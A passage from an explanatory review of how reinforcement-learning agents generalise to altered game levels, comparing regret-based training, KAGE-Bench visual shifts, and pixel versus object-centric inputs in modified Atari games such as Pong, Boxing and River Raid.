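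For ordinary training on randomly chosen levels to work, about 10% of the levels had to be of this kind in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. When this training failed, the agents still did well at the misleading goal, so they had not simply lost the ability to play.

The regret-based methods collect the levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return and train it on those. In the corner game, all of them worked when 1% of the levels separated the two goals. The most advanced method, which also creates altered copies of difficult levels, worked in all three games at every nonzero share of such levels tested, but it needed a program that calculated the exact best possible return in each level to do so.

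Without such a program, the method has to estimate the best return from the agent's own past results. In the key game, this made the method worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely got high returns in levels with many keys and few chests, so the method's estimate of the best return there was too low, and it underestimated the agent's regret.

The approach also depends on having levels that separate the two goals. If there are none in training, a method that only replays existing levels can't find one. The method that alters levels succeeded even then, but only when its alterations could separate the goals. The reward must also be correct in those levels. In CoinRun, for example, this would require a generator that can move the coin and a reward that still depends on collecting it.

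### Forward motion without finishing

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform game that looks similar to CoinRun but leaves the goal where it is and changes one visual factor at a time, while the rules and rewards stay the same. It has 34 pairs of training and test settings, in six groups. Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO agents ten times for each pair. The table gives the average distance travelled and the share of episodes in which the agent got far enough to count as finishing.

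| What changed | Distance, training look | Distance, new look | Success, training look | Success, new look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own appearance | 397 | 387 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Background | 463 | 323 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Distracting objects | 414 | 397 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Lighting effects | 426 | 338 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 431 | 381 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Colour of the ground and platforms | 452 | 434 | 0.86 | 0.32 |

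With new image filters, the agents still travelled almost 90% as far as before, but they rarely finished. An episode counts as a success if the agent travels at least 490 units before time runs out, so a small loss of distance was enough to make it fail. Unlike the CoinRun agent that kept running right without the coin, these agents were still pursuing the intended goal, but less well, because in this game the goal is to move right. The reward is for new forward progress, minus penalties for jumping, standing still and taking time, and there is no second goal that the agents could have been pursuing instead.

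Forward motion is also weak evidence of skill here. A policy that always presses right and jump, without looking at the screen, finishes in 59% of episodes, though it collects heavy penalties. The trained agents had a lower success rate in five of the six rows with a new look. In CoinRun, an agent has to avoid fatal obstacles to reach the end, so reaching it is much stronger evidence of skill.

Cherepanov and colleagues took the best value each measure reached at any point in training, so an agent's greatest distance and its highest success rate may come from different moments.

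Their background tests support the case for varied training. On new purple, lime and indigo backgrounds, the success rate fell by 98.9% for agents trained only on black and by 18.8% for agents trained on red, green and blue.

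## Comparing agents that see pixels with agents that see objects

Most of the studies so far changed the game and left the agent's input alone. Researchers can also keep a set of variants fixed and compare an agent that gets the usual greyscale frames with one that gets only the objects in them. If the pixel agent fails on a variant because of how the game looks, the object agent should play it normally, but if the cause is a change in how the game unfolds, the object agent should fail too.

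### Six inputs made from one frame

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained PPO agents on six kinds of input. One was the usual stack of four small greyscale frames. They made the other five with OCAtari, the software that reads objects from the console's memory:

- Object masks keep each object as it looks and black out everything else.
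- Binary masks turn every object into a white rectangle.
- Class masks also use rectangles, with a different shade for each type of object.
- Planes, also called object channels, give each type of object a black-and-white image of its own.
- An object list contains only numbers, such as positions and sizes, from the last two frames.

The researchers call the masking approach OCCAM. Giving each object a channel is an older idea. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) added one channel per detected object to the colour image, and Davidson's *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) added simple object representations to an existing type of agent. OCCAM replaces the pixels instead of adding object information to them, as both earlier designs did.

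All six agents trained for 40 million frames on each of the 12 original games (BankHeist has no results for the object list). The researchers then tested them on variants without further training, using three training runs per input and ten games per run. The table gives each agent's score on the original game and then on the variant.

| Variant | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes | Object list |
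|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, both fighters recoloured | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 97 → 97 | 99 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 271 → 289 | 380 → 374 | 49 → 47 |
| River Raid, new colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 8,160 → 8,164 | 7,954 → 7,995 | 3,934 → 3,583 |
| Amidar, enemies look like pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 | 449 → 526 | 526 → 108 | 199 → 322 |
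| River Raid, straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 8,160 → 2,833 | 7,954 → 2,932 | 3,934 → 3,063 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 32 → 5 | 33 → 8 | 30 → 0 |
| Pong, LazyEnemy | 21 → −4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 11 | 21 → 8 | 21 → 12 | 21 → −21 |

### Why recolouring is an easy test for most masks

The top three rows match the prediction. New colours ruined the pixel agent's score but barely affected the agents that received rectangles or lists.

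For those agents, however, the result was almost guaranteed. OCAtari reads positions from memory, and a binary mask draws the same white rectangle whatever colour the object is. The agent's input is therefore practically the same in both versions of the game, so its steady score doesn't show which cues it learned to use. The SCoBot that never saw the opponent's paddle in Pong passed the NoEnemy test for the same reason.

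Object masks keep each object's brightness, so recolouring still changes what the agent sees. In Boxing, the score of the agent with object masks dropped only from 97 to 77, while the pixel agent's fell to −2. In Breakout, the mask agent kept about half its score, compared with less than a fifth for the pixel agent. Removing the background therefore helped. One possible reason is that a recoloured fighter may be nearly the same grey as the ring but still stands out against black.

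Outside a console emulator, a program has to find the objects in the picture, and a change of colour could confuse that program instead of the agent. The Atari results do not include this source of error. *SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2026), a study of visual changes by a team other than OCCAM's, notes that most object-centric methods have a fixed number of object slots, must reconstruct the image or need extra training objectives.

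A change in appearance can affect an agent even when object detection is perfect. When the enemies in Amidar looked like pigs, the pixel agent played as before, but the agent with planes lost about 80% of its score. This is probably because OCAtari lists a pig as a different type of object from the usual enemy, so the pigs would appear in a channel where the network had never seen enemies. With class masks, the pigs would only be a different shade in the same image, and the class-mask agent's score didn't fall. If this is right, the planes agent depended on the label attached to an enemy, much as a pixel agent depends on its colour.

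### Masks that hide the river

The result in River Raid was the opposite of what was expected. In one variant, the river runs straight, with a constant width and no forks. The pixel agent's score fell slightly, within the uncertainty, but the scores of all four masked agents fell by nearly two thirds.

The masks black out the river along with the rest of the background, so these agents never see the banks they have to avoid. They still score about 8,000 on the original game, slightly more than the pixel agent. Blüml and colleagues explain that an agent can learn the river's shape by playing, and that changing the layout can then badly hurt its performance. Because the masks remove the banks, which are an intended cue, the agent has to rely on memory or on hints such as where enemy ships appear.

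The masks also remove the maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man, which leaves an agent little choice but to memorise the maze. Masked agents still outscored the pixel agent in the usual maze, where the one with planes reached 7,188 points compared with the pixel agent's 3,174. In three other mazes, the agent with planes scored between 120 and 264. The pixel agent did poorly there too (101 to 561), so seeing the walls wasn't enough to make it navigate by them.

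The Space Invaders result is harder to explain because the shields are presumably among the detected objects. Moving them three pixels lowered the score of the agent with object masks by 47% and that of the agent with class masks by 60%. The pixel agent's score, which was lower originally, didn't drop. Removing the background may have made the two agents with masks rely more on the shields, but the study includes no record of where they placed the cannon.

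### The lazy opponent with and without a background

In Pong, the masks keep both the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent that learns from them can still rely on the paddle instead of the ball, so LazyEnemy tests which cue the agent uses as well as whether the researchers removed the right objects.

All four masked agents beat the lazy opponent on average, while the pixel agent lost by about four points. When the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, all four masked agents still scored a perfect 21, although they had seen that paddle throughout training. The agent with the object list had received the positions of the same objects and also played ordinary Pong perfectly, but it scored −21 on both variants.

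Delfosse and colleagues had argued that correcting the Pong problem required extracting objects as symbols. Blüml and colleagues dispute this on the basis of these scores. They suggest that a convolutional network favours relations between nearby objects, and so favours the ball, which bounces off the player's paddle. A list of objects doesn't encode nearness in its structure, so a network that reads a list can use the opponent's vertical position as easily as the ball's.

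This can't be the whole explanation, because the pixel agent also used a convolutional network. Pong's background is plain, so an object mask removes little apart from the score display and the edges of the court. Perhaps the small ball was easier to see against black, which would make the agent more likely to use it as a cue. Training a pixel agent on frames with higher contrast would test this.

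The ranking of the four masks is also uncertain. The scores above come from games without sticky actions. With sticky actions, the agent with object masks scored 12 instead of 20 against the lazy opponent, and the agent with planes scored 17 instead of 12. Without sticky actions, the confidence intervals for binary masks and planes ran from about −2 to 20, so some of those agents had probably still learned to depend on the opponent.

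### Decision trees and parked cars

The larger HackAtari comparison by Blüml and colleagues added SCoBots, the decision trees that choose actions from relations such as the distance between two objects. On the 15 variations that people also played, colour changes had little effect on most of the object-centric agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance.

SCoBots lost the least, with their human-normalised score falling by about 20% over all the variations. They lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games in the human study. Their advantage was clearest in Freeway. When every car was stopped, the SCoBot's score rose from 30 to 41, much as people's scores did, while the score of a network that received an object list fell from 31 to 0. Both agents got their information from OCAtari. The comparison doesn't include the rules of the SCoBot's decision tree, but the tree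 may have tested whether a car was close and about to hit the chicken, which still works when no car moves.

The trees also scored poorly under other simplifications. In Frostbite, the SCoBot's score fell from 1,931 to 70 when the ice blocks stopped moving, even though this change helped people a great deal. In BankHeist, its score fell from 720 to 108 with the two extra police cars. The Ms. Pac-Man tree scored 3,620 in the usual maze but 90 in each of three others, where random play earned about 190 to 230.

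An agent that plays poorly can also show a small percentage loss. The SCoBot for Breakout scored about 21 with and without the red paddle and ball. PPO with pixels scored 391 on the original game, so the SCoBot's score had much less room to fall.

The masked agents in the HackAtari comparison came from the OCCAM study, and their scores match on the games the two studies share, so their results here do not independently confirm that study. These agents had trained for 40 million frames and the pixel agents for 200 million. This difference makes it harder to compare the two groups' skill on the original games and could also affect how they respond to a variant.

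### Boxing from the other side

Two variations of Boxing separate appearance from position. One colours the agent's fighter red, and the other swaps the two fighters' positions. The table gives scores from the HackAtari comparison, with 95% confidence intervals for the swap where they are clear. Random play scores about 1 on the original game and both variations.

| Agent and input | Original | Fighter coloured red | Positions swapped |
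|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pixels | 99 | −1 | 57 (34 to 68) |
| PPO, object masks | 94 | 80 | −53 (−77 to −11) |
| PPO, binary masks | 96 | 96 | −65 (−97 to −18) |
| PPO, class masks | 94 | 95 | 29 (−12 to 65) |
| PPO, planes | 97 | 96 | 37 (−14 to 77) |
| PPO, object list | 87 | 87 | −35 (−42 to −31) |
| SCoBot | 51 | 51 | 63 |
| IMPALA, pixels | 94 | −3 | 94 (92 to 97) |

The red fighter sharply lowered PPO's score when the agent saw pixels, but not when it saw any of the masks. Extra training doesn't explain this difference, because every agent in the OCCAM study trained for 40 million frames, and the pixel agent's score also fell to −2 there when the fighters changed colour.

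The swap hurt the agents with object masks and binary masks much more than the pixel agent. For class masks and planes, the intervals are too wide to tell whether the same is true. The masked agents may have done worse because they trained for only 40 million frames, and there was no pixel agent with that little training to compare them with. Longer training doesn't guarantee success, though, since C51, a pixel agent trained for 200 million frames, fell from 77 to −16 after the swap.

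In Boxing, binary masks turn both fighters into white rectangles, so the agent has to work out which one it controls. In training, it could do this from the side where each fighter starts. An agent that relies on this cue might confuse itself with its opponent when the starting sides are swapped. Removing colour as a possible cue would then have made the agent more dependent on starting position.

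This can't explain every result. Object masks still show the difference in brightness between the fighters, and an object list identifies each one, yet both agents scored far below random play. Perhaps they moved away from the opponent or stood still while he punched. A recording of the first few seconds would help explain the scores, because an agent that has memorised the usual arrangement should head for where the opponent normally stands, while one that uses the intended cue should head for the opponent.

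People didn't play the swapped version, so there is no evidence that it is a simplification. The game may be just as easy from the other side, or the computer's fighter may behave differently there.

### IMPALA's opposite strengths

IMPALA received pixels and played no worse after the swap. It also played well despite several other gameplay changes. When the fish in Fishing Derby appeared on different sides, its score fell only from 34 to 27, while PPO's fell from 41 to −98 and DQN's from 32 to −90. With Freeway's cars parked, IMPALA scored 35, compared with its usual 33. Its average over all the variations stayed above expert human level.

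In Boxing, at least, the pixel-based agent played well from the other side but couldn't handle a red fighter, the opposite of the agents with object and binary masks. So an agent doesn't need objects as input to cope with a changed game. But this agent isn't robust in general, since its performance fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 variations in the human study.

The Boxing swap may overstate IMPALA's strength. Rounded to the nearest point, IMPALA's score and confidence interval were the same before and after the swap, so the swap may not have taken effect in the separate software used for IMPALA. The same doubt applies to its LazyEnemy score. A recorded frame would show whether the changes took effect.

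Some agents with object input also handled the change in Fishing Derby, but performance depended on the format of that input. The agent with object masks scored 20 on the original and 23 on the variation, and the score of the one with planes fell from 47 to 30. The agents with binary and class masks scored −81 and −62 on the original, so they had never learned to play the game well.

### A better cue or fewer cues

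These results may mean that object input leads agents to the cues their designers intended, or only that it removes some wrong cues before training starts. Removing them can be enough in practice. For example, an agent can't use the score display to keep track of where it is in Amidar if it never receives the display, and colour changes can't make it fail if its input doesn't include colour.

But whoever builds the mask has to decide what the agent needs, and blacking out the river was a bad decision for that variant. Deleting cues also doesn't remove a shortcut that relies on the objects themselves. For example, the Pong tree compared the two paddles even though the ball was on its list of objects.

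A test can show that an agent has moved towards the intended cue only if both that cue and the shortcut remain in the agent's input. LazyEnemy is the best example among these variants. The masked agents did much better on it than the pixel agent, which supports the view that they moved towards the intended cue in Pong. The agent given an object list failed completely, so receiving objects can't by itself explain the improvement.

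A later study avoids the deletion problem by keeping the pixels. In *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) tested object channels on altered Atari games, both alone and combined with raw pixels. They report that the channels made agents substantially more robust without further training, while keeping them competitive on the original games. The combined input also improved robustness over pixels alone and required less training.

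That last finding is the strongest support for the optimistic reading. The agent with the combined input could still have used every cue in the picture, so adding the channels must have changed which cues it learned to rely on. But it may not have settled on the intended cue, because the channels make every listed object easier to use, including the opponent's paddle in Pong.

River Raid would be a good game to study more closely. If the agent with both inputs learned to steer by the visible banks and to recognise enemies from their channels, it should keep its score on the straight river. New colours might still disrupt how it sees the banks, but not how it recognises enemies. A researcher could measure steering and enemy recognition separately by counting crashes into the banks and shots that hit.
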